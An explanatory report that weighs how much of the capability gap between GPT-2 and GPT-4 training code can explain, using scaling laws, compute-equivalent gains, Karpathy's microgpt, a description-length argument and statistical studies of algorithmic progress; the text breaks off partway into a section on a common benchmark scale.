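# How much of the capability gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 can training code explain?

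## What separates GPT-2 from GPT-4, and what the claim about code says

GPT-2 and GPT-4 are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-2 could write a few plausible paragraphs but then tended to repeat itself or drift off topic. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers. Both use the Transformer, a network design from 2017, and both learned by predicting text. Between the two models, the methods and the text changed, and the amount of computing grew by a factor of about ten thousand.

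People disagree about which of these changes caused most of the capability gap. Some credit the training code. The program that trains a language model can fit on a few pages, while the resulting model takes up gigabytes or terabytes and may cost millions of dollars in computing, and they conclude that those few pages determine how good the model is. Whether that holds for GPT-2 and GPT-4 depends on exactly what the claim means and how one measures the gap.

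### How training turns code, data and computing into a model

The training code describes a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions arranged in many layers. These calculations use a great many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) explains a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes of the network. The weights start out random, so the network's predictions are useless at first.

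The data is text, which a preparatory program cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Training repeats the same steps on one batch of text after another. The code feeds the batch to the network, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token at every position, and the code compares these probabilities with the tokens that actually follow. A part of the code called the optimizer then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right tokens more probable. For GPT-2, a batch was 512 stretches of up to 1,024 tokens, so each adjustment used about half a million predictions.

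The measure of error is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. For a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token n | all the tokens before it)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, about 2.08. If the probability is one in four, the loss is about 1.39. Lower is better, but the loss on real text never reaches zero, because even the best model can't always be certain of the next word.

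Training compute is the total number of operations in the run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per parameter per token processed. When the training loop stops, the weights are the model. Running it requires the weights and the description of the network, but no longer the training text or the optimizer.

This long first stage is called pretraining. Most current systems then go through post-training, in which developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the code rewards good answers and penalises bad ones.

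Much of the argument about code depends on the difference between training code and a training recipe. "Training code" here means the program that defines the network, the optimizer and the training loop, along with its settings, such as the size of each update to the network. It doesn't include the data. The "training recipe" is the code plus the choices of data, data preparation and model size. A team that filters spam out of its training text changes its recipe but not its training code.

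### The two models side by side

| | GPT-2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2019 | March 2023 |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | undisclosed |
| Training text | 40 GB; 4 to 10 billion tokens (estimates) | about 13 trillion tokens (estimate) |
| Training compute | about 10²¹ FLOP (estimate) | about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (estimate) |
| Post-training | none | reinforcement learning from human feedback |
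| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.4% | 86.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 38.4% to 48.9% | 95.3% |
| Time horizon on software tasks | 2 seconds | 4 minutes |

OpenAI was fairly open about GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe a network of 1,542 million parameters in 48 layers, trained on WebText, about 8 million documents collected from links that Reddit users had upvoted. *Scaling up* (2025), from the research and statistics site Our World in Data, puts this at 4 billion tokens; the usual conversion of four bytes to a token would make it 10 billion. Either way, the model must have read the same text many times, since a single pass through 10 billion tokens would have taken only about 10²⁰ FLOP. Radford and colleagues note that all their models still underfit WebText and that performance on unseen text was still improving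 with more training, so more computing alone, with the same code and data, would have made a better GPT-2.

The compute figure for GPT-2 is estimated from the hardware used to train it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Willison (2026) quotes, says the model was trained on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at a cost of about $43,000. Each chip peaks at about 123 trillion operations a second, so 32 of them could do at most about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations in that time. Real runs reach only a fraction of the peak, so 10²¹ is a reasonable round estimate. Other estimates go as high as 4 × 10²¹.

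OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The available figures are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates the training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and marks the number "low-precision". Epoch calculated it from the hardware and the length of the run, which was 90 to 100 days according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). For some other models with undisclosed training details, Epoch infers compute from test scores, and using those estimates to explain test scores would be circular. The GPT-4 estimate avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on test scores.

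The figure of 13 trillion tokens is also an estimate, which Our World in Data takes from Epoch's data. If both numbers are right, the six-operations rule implies that GPT-4 uses roughly 270 billion parameters for each token, about 175 times as many as GPT-2. GPT-4's total parameter count could be much larger, because some network designs use only part of their weights at a time.

"GPT-2-scale" can mean 1.5 billion parameters or 10²¹ FLOP of training compute, and one no longer implies the other. Training a network with GPT-2's parameter count on GPT-4's 13 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than a hundred times what GPT-2 took. If a modern model with GPT-2's parameter count beats GPT-2, the main reason may therefore be that it was trained with more compute. From here on, "GPT-2-scale" refers to training compute unless parameters are mentioned.

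The test scores also need care, because GPT-2 and GPT-4 were tested under different conditions. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) found that GPT-2 got 32.4% right after they fine-tuned it on question-answering data. Guessing gives 25%, and people without special training, recruited online, got 34.5%. OpenAI gave GPT-4 only five worked examples in the prompt, and it got 86.4%, close to the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimate for experts. The difference in procedure probably helped GPT-2, so the true gap is unlikely to be smaller than the scores suggest.

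HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. In *Surface Form Competition* (2021), the largest GPT-2 gets 38.4% with no examples in the prompt, or 48.9% if the scoring corrects for the length of the answers. GPT-4 got 95.3% with ten examples. The scoring rule alone changes GPT-2's result by about ten points, so such numbers support only rough comparisons.

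METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, devised a third measure, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-2 a horizon of 2 seconds. One of its tasks, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes, about as long as a person needs to look up a fact online. The ratio of 120 is rough because the GPT-4 estimate uses a later suite of 228 tasks, while the GPT-2 estimate uses 170.

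Post-training seems to explain very little of the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 on exam questions, even though GPT-2 had no post-training. OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback on multiple-choice exams, and the two versions did equally well on average. The gap on tests like MMLU is therefore mostly due to pretraining, which is the part researchers can measure best. Post-training may matter more for following instructions or keeping up a useful conversation.

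### Four versions of the claim

"The code matters most" can mean at least four things, and an argument for one of them often passes for an argument for another.

1. The code-only reading: swap GPT-2's training code for GPT-4's, keep the data and the compute as they were, and most of the gap closes.
2. The recipe reading: code and data together close most of the gap at fixed compute.
3. The information reading: most of the information in the finished model is already in the code.
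4. The ownership reading: the code is worth more to whoever has it than the weights or the chips would be.

Almost any combination of these readings could be true. If careful selection of text accounted for most of the improvement between 2019 and 2023, the recipe reading could be true and the code-only reading false. Someone could accept the information reading, which concerns what a single model is made of, and still believe that GPT-4 outperforms GPT-2 entirely because of bigger computers. The ownership reading depends on what the owner already has. A company with idle chips, plenty of text and outdated methods might gain a great deal from a rival's code, while a person with one laptop would do much better with the weights.

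Only the code-only and recipe readings are about shares of the gap, so the arithmetic below applies only to them. Which of the two a published figure supports depends on what it counts. Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean a fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The term covers more than code. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes improvements in data quality and training techniques, and *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also from Epoch AI, calls the term a bit of a misnomer for that reason. A measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore tests the recipe reading, but gives at best an upper limit for the code-only reading.

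### Putting methods and compute on one scale

To say what fraction of the gap methods explain, one needs a common unit for a better optimizer and a bigger data center. The usual choice is compute, and what makes it possible is the scaling law: a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute. The version OpenAI used for GPT-4 has compute alone as its input:

L(F) = a × Fᵇ + c

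Here F is the training compute, a is positive, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. OpenAI fitted this curve to runs that used as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. The smallest of these runs used roughly as much compute as GPT-2, so OpenAI must have had models trained with GPT-4's methods and about GPT-2's compute. Comparing those models with GPT-2 would come close to settling the question, but OpenAI published their loss only on its own internal code and gave no figure for GPT-2 on that code.

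A better method gives a lower curve. Suppose the old method needs ten times the compute to get down to the loss that the new method reaches. That factor is the compute-equivalent gain, A:

L_new(F) = L_old(A × F)

On a chart with compute along the bottom, the new curve is the old one moved to the left by a factor of A. Epoch AI calls the product A × F "effective compute", the amount of compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. Effective compute can also be defined with a test score instead of loss, but the answer may then change, because a method can save a lot of compute on one test and little on another. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises this problem of what a "level of performance" is.

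With A in hand, the split follows in a few steps. Call GPT-2's training compute F₂ and GPT-4's F₄, and let C be their ratio, F₄/F₂. Someone who insisted on 2019 methods would have needed A × F₄ to match GPT-4. Compared with what GPT-2 actually used, that is an increase of A × F₄/F₂, or A × C. The whole gap is thus a factor of A × C, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log A + log C. The part that belongs to methods is:

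share of the gap = log A / (log A + log C)

Suppose, as an invented example, that C is 10,000 and A is 10. The old method would then have needed 100,000 times GPT-2's compute to reach GPT-4. That is five factors of ten, four from compute and one from methods, so methods explain 20% of the gap.

The estimates above put C between about 5,000 (using the high figure for GPT-2) and 21,000 (using the low one). A round 10,000 falls within that range, and the choice hardly matters because of the logarithm. With A at 10, the share is 21% if C is 5,000 and 19% if C is 21,000.

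This scheme counts more text as compute and better text as method. The scaling law assumes that a larger run also trains on more text, so C already includes the jump from billions of tokens to trillions. In studies of the whole training recipe, A includes the effect of how the text was selected and prepared.

The formula gives a simple test. Methods carry more than half of the gap only if log A is greater than log C, which means that A must be greater than C. For GPT-2 and GPT-4 that is a compute-equivalent gain of about 10,000. Spread over the four years between the models, it comes to tenfold a year, since 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. (The uncertainty in C moves this threshold between about 8.5-fold and 12-fold.)

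| Compute-equivalent gain, A | Yearly pace over four years | Share of the gap at C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3× | 11% |
| 10 | 1.8× | 20% |
| 100 | 3.2× | 33% |
| 1,000 | 5.6× | 43% |
| 10,000 | 10× | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 32× | 60% |

Tenfold a year is a demanding requirement but not an absurd one. Epoch AI has estimated roughly threefold a year for pretraining up to 2023, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, with post-training included.

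### Why logarithms, and where the split becomes arbitrary

In the table, a method that saves 99% of the compute (A = 100) gets credit for only a third of the gap. Some readers will find this suspicious and may wonder whether plain differences would be fairer.

With plain differences, the share credited to each improvement depends on which came first. The invented example shows this when effective compute is measured in multiples of GPT-2's compute. If the extra compute comes first, effective compute rises from 1 to 10,000, and the better method then lifts it to 100,000. The method seems to have contributed 90,000 of the 99,999 units gained, or 90%. If the method comes first, it lifts effective compute from 1 to 10, and its share is only 9 of the 99,999 units, or less than 0.01%, even though the final model is the same. In logarithms, the method contributes one factor of ten in either order.

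Another solution is to average over the possible orders, which gives what economists call a Shapley value. In the example, the method's share is then 45%, more than double the logarithmic 20%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a Shapley decomposition in linear units to divide progress between pairs of models, so its percentages are not comparable with shares from the formula above. Where a study reports both a percentage and a compute-equivalent gain, the gain is safer to use. Logarithms also suit this field because progress comes in multiples, so doubling compute helps about as much at the bottom of the range as it does further up, at least while the loss is well above its floor.

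The logarithmic share is well defined only if A is the same at every scale, and some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain grows with training compute. Suppose a new method is worth a factor of 10 at GPT-2's compute and a factor of 1,000 at GPT-4's. An experiment at GPT-2's compute would give a share of 20%, one at GPT-4's would give 43%, and both measurements would be correct. The additional factor of 100 requires both the new method and the large run, so it can't be divided between them, just as a field's area can't be divided between its length and its width. For GPT-4, the relevant figure is the one measured at GPT-4's compute, but most experiments are far smaller.

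The formula also counts some effects of code as compute. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP needs software that keeps a very large number of chips working together for three months. OpenAI describes building infrastructure and optimization methods that behave predictably across scales as a main focus of the GPT-4 project, partly because tuning a run of that size by trial and error is impractical. The 2019 code probably could not have used GPT-4's hardware at all. A defender of the code-only reading could fairly credit code with some of C, but such software gives access to compute and does not replace it. At GPT-2's budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the ability to coordinate a giant cluster would have made almost no difference.

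## How short training code is, and what its length proves

People who credit the code often start with how short it is. The most minimal example is Karpathy's *microgpt*, published in February 2026, which trains a small GPT-2-style network in 200 lines of plain Python with no outside libraries. "Everything else is just efficiency", he writes. The file is short enough to go through part by part.

### What the 200 lines contain

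The program downloads about 32,000 first names and learns to invent new ones. Its tokenizer uses 27 tokens, one for each letter of the alphabet and one to mark where a name begins and ends.

The network comes next. It is a function that takes a token and its position and returns a score for every possible next token. The function looks up one list of 16 weights for the token and another for the position, then adds the two lists. An attention step compares the current token with the earlier ones and draws information from those that match best. Earlier tokens can influence the prediction only through this step. A small two-layer network then processes the result. The attention step and the small network together form one layer of the model. microgpt has one such layer and 4,192 weights in all, while GPT-2 has 48 layers.

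The loss is the one defined earlier, with letters as tokens. To reduce it, the program has to calculate which way to move each weight. It records every addition and multiplication used to compute the loss, then works backwards through them using the chain rule from calculus. This gives each weight a gradient, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The optimizer, a standard method called Adam, keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses both to calculate how far to move the weight.

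The loop repeats these steps 1,000 times, using one name each time, and takes about a minute on a laptop. The loss falls from about 3.3, the level of random guessing among 27 tokens, to about 2.37. This means the model's typical probability for the right token rises from one in 27 to about one in 11. The trained model produces names such as "karia" and "vialan".

But "just efficiency" covers a lot. By the six-operations rule, that minute of training uses about 2 × 10⁸ FLOP. At the same speed, GPT-2's 10²¹ FLOP would take roughly ten million years.

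Karpathy's older *nanoGPT* is a practical version of the same thing. It has about 300 lines for the network and 300 for the training loop, and it trains the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in about four days on eight A100 chips. It is short partly because it relies on PyTorch, a large library that computes the gradients and runs the calculations on the chips. Karpathy also wrote llm.c, which doesn't use PyTorch and had grown to 4,000 lines by May 2024. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes it training the same model in an hour and a half.

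The code that OpenAI released for GPT-2 is also short, but it isn't training code. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights, and releasing only a much smaller model with the code to generate text from it. The file that defines the network has 174 lines and contains no optimizer or training loop. *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* (2023) shortens the text-generating code to 60 lines, which work only once the user loads the weights OpenAI trained.

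| | Training code | Training text | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | about 10 KB | about 230 KB | 17 KB |
| GPT-2, largest version | about 30 KB (nanoGPT's rewrite) | 40 GB | 6.43 GB |
| Kimi K3 | unknown | unknown | 1.56 TB |

The code sizes are estimates that assume 50 characters a line, and the figure for microgpt's weights assumes four bytes each. The size of GPT-2's weights comes from Hugging Face's *gpt2-xl / pytorch_model.bin* and is about 200,000 times the size of nanoGPT's code. The size of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, comes from Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Its weights take up only about four and a half bits each. At four bytes each, like GPT-2's, they would fill 11 TB.

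### What a frontier run adds

Training a leading model takes more than 600 lines of code. Karpathy lists what production systems change and says that none of it alters the core algorithm. Developers first remove duplicates from trillions of tokens of text, filter the text for quality and mix it across subjects. The network has some different parts, such as layers that use only some of their weights for each token. Training runs on thousands of chips for months, with numbers stored at reduced precision to save time and memory. Chips fail during a run that long, so the software has to save its state regularly and resume from the last good copy. Reinforcement learning follows pretraining and needs its own software.

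Moonshot published some of this layer along with Kimi K3's weights, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). The release included three pieces of training infrastructure called MoonEP, FlashKDA and AgentEnv. Their names suggest that MoonEP spreads a model's parts over many chips, FlashKDA speeds up its attention step, and AgentEnv provides environments in which agents practise tasks.

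The total length of this code at a frontier laboratory is not public, but the size comparison would still hold if it were long. The Chrome browser has perhaps 30 million lines of code, or about 1.5 GB at 50 characters per line, and Kimi K3's weights are a thousand times bigger.

Much of this additional code exists to keep the chips busy. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), guesses that such optimizations could make a careless early implementation 20 times faster on the same hardware. He notes that these gains are limited, because no chip can be more than 100% busy. This report counts such optimizations as access to compute.

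### The argument from brevity

Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A training program computes the weights from the data and a random seed, the number that fixes all the program's random choices.
2. The program is tiny next to the data and the weights.
3. A small edit to the program can change every weight.
4. So the program has more leverage over the quality of the model than anything else.

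John Carmack, the video game programmer who founded the AI company Keen Technologies, argues something close to this. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* (February 2023), he predicts that artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn any intellectual task a person can, will need "a few tens of thousands of lines of code". He says the core of GPT-3 and similar systems takes only thousands of lines, on top of large frameworks. *The code for AGI will be simple* (Clark, 2022) quotes an earlier interview in which Carmack said the present might be "the highest leverage moment for a single individual" in history.

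Carmack concludes that one person could write the program. This is closest to the ownership reading, and it doesn't imply that code accounts for most of the difference between one model and the next. He also gives scale a role, describing both the brain and current AI as "a simple program exploited at massive scale".

Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace language models eventually. It would get from random weights to general intelligence with very little compute and without depending on training data. If he is right, nearly all of that system's ability would have to come from its code. But he contrasts it with language models on this point, so his forecast isn't evidence about GPT-4.

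### The comparison with the genome

Carmack supports his estimate mainly with a comparison to human DNA, which he says holds less than a gigabyte of information. (It has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so at two bits each it holds about 775 MB.) The part that specifies the brain is perhaps 40 MB, yet the adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and up to 100 trillion connections. Even at one byte per connection, storing 100 trillion connections would take 2.5 million times as much space as the specification.

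This works reasonably well as a proof that a short description can be enough to build an intelligent system. Carmack's estimate of tens of thousands of lines is loose, though. At 50 characters per line, 40 MB would be 800,000 lines of code, and he gets to the lower figure only by assuming that the genome is wasteful ("not tightly coded"). The genome also needs a living cell to read it, much as nanoGPT needs PyTorch.

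The comparison is better evidence of what code could do than of what it did between 2019 and 2023. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 130 million by the age of 18, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 13 trillion tokens estimated for GPT-4. People also learn by seeing and acting, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that much better learning programs are possible. It doesn't show that GPT-4's developers had found one. The genome also doesn't explain why one adult knows chemistry and another doesn't, since schooling alone can produce that difference between two people with almost identical DNA.

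### Where the steps lead

The premise that weights follow from code, data and seed is correct. *How a GPT Works Line by Line* explains that everyone who runs microgpt gets identical results because the program sets its seed to 42. Large runs are harder to repeat to the last digit, because many chips working in parallel may add numbers in a slightly different order, but the principle is the same.

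The seed is a problem for the argument that shorter inputs have more leverage. It's two characters long, much shorter than the code, and changing it to 43 would alter practically every weight. Yet the new model would be about as good as the old one. A short input can therefore change all the numbers in a model without making it any better or worse.

Some edits to training code change a model's quality. For example, deleting the minus sign in front of the logarithm in microgpt's loss produces a model that learns to avoid the right letter. This shows that the code has to be correct. GPT-2's code was already correct, so the code's contribution to the gap depends on how much the code of 2023 improved on it, and counting characters can't measure that improvement.

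Other short edits change the compute or the data, which people don't normally call code. The line "num_steps = 1000" sets how long microgpt trains, and adding three zeros would multiply the training compute by a thousand. Another line holds the address of the file of names. Karpathy suggests replacing the names with city names or short poems, which the same program would learn just as readily. If every edit to the file counts as a contribution of code, then the effects of compute and data count as contributions of code too, and the claim becomes true by definition.

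Model size is also a setting in the code. Microgpt's weights take up about as much space as its code because its network is so small. Changing four numbers in the code (one layer to 48, a width of 16 to 1,600, four attention heads to 25 and a maximum length of 16 tokens to 1,024) would add six characters to the file and raise the number of weights from 4,192 to about 1.5 billion, the size of GPT-2. Those four numbers account for the enormous ratio of weights to code at that size. Running the enlarged program would require vastly more computing.

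OpenAI's own models show that the same training file can produce weaker or stronger results. The company trained GPT-2 in four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. When it released the 345-million version in May 2019, it said the model produced coherent text more easily than the smallest version but less easily than the largest. Karpathy wrote in 2024, in the post that Willison quotes, that GPT-3 "didn't change too much at all about the model" apart from doubling the length of text it could take in. The largest version of GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 300 times GPT-2's compute.

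Weaker methods can be just as short, so a program's length doesn't show how good its method is. Henry, in *Microgpt.dev*, describes a text-predicting program that Karpathy published in 2015. It used a recurrent network, the design that Transformers later replaced. It had about 112 lines, fewer than microgpt, though it used a numerical library that microgpt does without.

### Where the information in the weights comes from

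The information reading, on which most of the information in a finished model is already in the code, allows a more exact test. Computer scientists define the information in a file as the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as the file's description length or Kolmogorov complexity. Since training code, data and seed together produce the weights, they set an upper limit:

information in the weights ≤ length of the code + information in the data + length of the seed

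Strictly, there is also a small constant that depends on the programming language. For GPT-2, the code term is about 30 KB and the seed is a few bytes. The text takes up 40 GB, but it is repetitive and compresses well. OpenAI reports that GPT-2 could encode a standard sample of Wikipedia at 0.93 bits per character, compared with eight in plain storage. At that rate, the 40 GB would shrink to about 4.7 GB, still some 150,000 times the size of the code.

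The weights must hold far more than 30 KB of information, though this limit doesn't show how much they hold. A bare list of 50,000 English words would take about 400 KB, and GPT-2 can use such words in sensible sentences. OpenAI also found that GPT-2 wrote best about topics common in its training text, such as Brexit and *The Lord of the Rings*. None of this information is in the code, so the information reading is false for models of this kind.

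The same inequality can be used to credit either the code or the data, depending on which is already available. Someone who has the 40 GB of text and the seed needs only another 30 KB to specify every weight of GPT-2, which may be why the brevity argument feels convincing. But the same reasoning would give all the credit to the data if the code were already available and only the text were missing. Description length also leaves out running time, which accounts for all of the difference in compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4. A program that trains for three months can differ by only a few digits from one that trains for a minute.

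Bits are also a poor measure of ability, since a memorised string of random characters can take more bits than a useful rule of arithmetic. In a July 2024 passage reproduced in Willison's *13 posts tagged “gpt-2”*, Karpathy argued that models were so large because training made them memorise the internet. He predicted that GPT-2 would be a strong model by 2024 standards if trained on a "perfect training set", though perhaps with a lower MMLU score because it would remember less chemistry. This is not an experimental result, but if the prediction is correct, better data would greatly improve GPT-2 without any change to the network.

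### What a single line can cost

The most persuasive argument for the importance of code is that even a very short setting can be hard to find. Microgpt's learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, is 0.01, just four characters. Karpathy writes that at large scale such settings need precise tuning, and the right values depend on model size, batch size and the make-up of the data. A mistake can waste millions of dollars, so teams first run many smaller experiments to predict what will work. Picking one value out of a thousand adds only about ten bits to a program, but finding it could take a thousand training runs if nothing guides the search. Byrnes gives a similar reason for why researchers corrected the standard balance between model size and data only in 2022, which is that testing the alternatives meant paying for many very large runs.

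A short program can therefore embody a great deal of work. C, the ratio of training compute, counts only the final runs, so the computing used to find good settings appears in the formula as better methods. Short code is easy to copy, however hard it was to discover. But a setting that took a lot of work to find doesn't necessarily have a large effect, because researchers can do a thousand runs to find one that saves only 2% of the compute.

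We can't calculate A, the compute-equivalent gain, from the length of the code, so we can't use length to work out what share of the gap the code explains. A 600-line program is compatible with both of the opposing views Byrnes describes about how much there was to gain. One is that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow, and the other is that thousands of person-years of small discoveries add up to improvements of several orders of magnitude.

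Byrnes thinks the history of language models favours the first school. He guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and the 2022 correction, come to less than a factor of 10. Using that figure for A would put the code's share of the gap below 20%. The share for 2019 to 2023 would be smaller still, because his estimate covers the years up to 2026. But it's a quick estimate by someone who says he has no experience of training language models. His first version put the factor at 3 to 5, and he raised it after readers commented.

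## Statistical studies of past models

Byrnes's factor of 10 is one person's guess. Measuring A, the compute-equivalent gain, directly would require training models with 2019 methods on more and more compute until one matched GPT-4. That would cost more than GPT-4 did, unless methods have got worse since 2019. Researchers have instead collected published results for hundreds of models and estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given performance has fallen. These estimates cover whole training recipes, so they are upper limits on the gain from code alone.

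### How a regression separates methods from compute

If two models have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same amount of text, but the one released three years later predicts text better, the recipe must have improved. Compute is probably the reason when a model predicts text better than a smaller one released the same month. Published models rarely form such neat pairs, so studies use a regression, which makes both comparisons at once by finding the formula that best fits the whole collection.

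The standard example is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. It starts from a scaling law with two inputs:

L = E + P/Nᵅ + Q/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The second term is the error that comes from having a limited network, and the third is the error that comes from having limited text. P, Q, α and β are constants. Nothing in this law changes with time, so Ho's team replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow with the publication date:

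effective N = N × e^(g × t)

effective D = D × e^(h × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. If effective D is twice D, a recipe from time t gets as much out of one token as the reference recipe got out of two. The regression finds the values of g, h and the constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the real ones.

In the main fit, g is about 0.06 and h about 0.9, so each year effective parameters grew by 6% and effective text grew 2.5-fold. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a fixed loss fell by the product of the two, about 2.6-fold a year. It halved every ln 2/(g + h) years, or just under nine months. Ho's team also refitted the formula to random resamples of the data and reported a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

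Only the sum of g and h can be estimated reliably. Neither is distinguishable from zero on its own, because a resample that raises one tends to lower the other. The regression therefore can't show whether networks or the use of text improved more, and it can't distinguish better use of text from improvements in the text itself.

### What went into the fit

The team gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They had all the information they needed (size, amount of training text, date and loss) for 231 of them. The losses come from three standard test sets: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which are made of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. The main analysis used at most three models from each paper so that a few papers wouldn't dominate.

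The study compared about 90 versions of the formula above by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. The ten best versions together gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, usually rounded to "about 8 months". At this pace, a year of improvements in methods lowers perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by about 10%.

Much of the history covered by the study predates GPT-2. More than half of the models aren't Transformers, and the team estimates that switching to the Transformer improved performance as much as using 7.2 times more compute. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so that gain isn't part of the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If progress had slowed after the switch, the long-run average would overstate progress from 2019 to 2023. But when the team allowed the rate to change in 2018, they found slightly faster progress in the later years.

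The study's most quoted figure is a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so methods would account for 42% of the combined gain over this longer period, measured on a log scale. Ho's team calls the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation, and no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a gain of only about 8-fold to 20-fold from its small training runs.

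### The share for GPT-2 and GPT-4

GPT-2 and GPT-4 came out 49 months apart. With a halving every eight months, that is just over six halvings:

A = 2^(49/8) ≈ 70

share of the gap = log 70 / (log 70 + log 10,000) = 1.84 / 5.84 ≈ 32%

The interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months. At 5 months, A is 890 and methods explain 42% of the gap, while at 14 months, A is 11 and the share falls to 21%. To explain half of the gap, methods would have to halve the compute requirement every 3.7 months.

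The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, from later in 2024, gives a less certain estimate. Its preferred formula gives 6.1 months, which would raise the share to 38%. Across all versions of the formula, the 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a share between 14% and 65%. Ho's team says there is reason to be sceptical of the fastest estimates. The central estimate is well below half in both versions of the paper, but the statistics alone don't rule out that methods account for more than half.

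The study also divides the progress between pairs of models into scaling and methods. From a 2018 Transformer to GPT-2, it attributes 95% of the improvement to scaling and 5% to methods. The share from methods is 7% from the same Transformer to GPT-3, and 13% from that Transformer to Gopher, a large DeepMind model from 2021. From a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-2, the share is 25%. Epoch AI summarises the range for methods over all pairs as 5% to 40%.

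These percentages come from the Shapley method in linear units, so they can't be compared with the 32%. They are so low for the pairs nearest to GPT-2 partly because the formula measures improvements in training methods only by release date. Two models released within about a year of each other therefore show almost no difference in method, whatever their developers changed. No pair begins with GPT-2 or ends with GPT-4, and the fit can't include GPT-4 because its size and training text are secret.

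In an appendix, Ho's team looks for later models that matched GPT-2's loss with less compute, without using the formula. The compute needed to reach GPT-2's level halved every 5.9 months, which amounts to a 320-fold reduction over 49 months and a share of 38%. For the level of Megatron-LM, an Nvidia model also from 2019, the halving time was 14.9 months, which gives only a tenfold reduction and a share of 20%. The two levels are almost the same, with losses from 2.79 to 2.93 in the first group of models and from 2.87 to 3.06 in the second. Because such a small change in the target alters the rate by a factor of 2.5, the direct count is too noisy to give a reliable share, though both results are well below half.

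### A common scale for newer models

A low loss on Wikipedia text is only indirect evidence that a model can pass exams or write programs. Benchmarks test such abilities more directly, but most are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by joining 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and assumed that

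score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit assigns one capability to each model and one difficulty and slope to each benchmark. Since many models took several tests, a model that took only easy ones can be compared with a model that took only hard ones. GPT-4 ends up at 1.60 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 2.65.

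The second step relates capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

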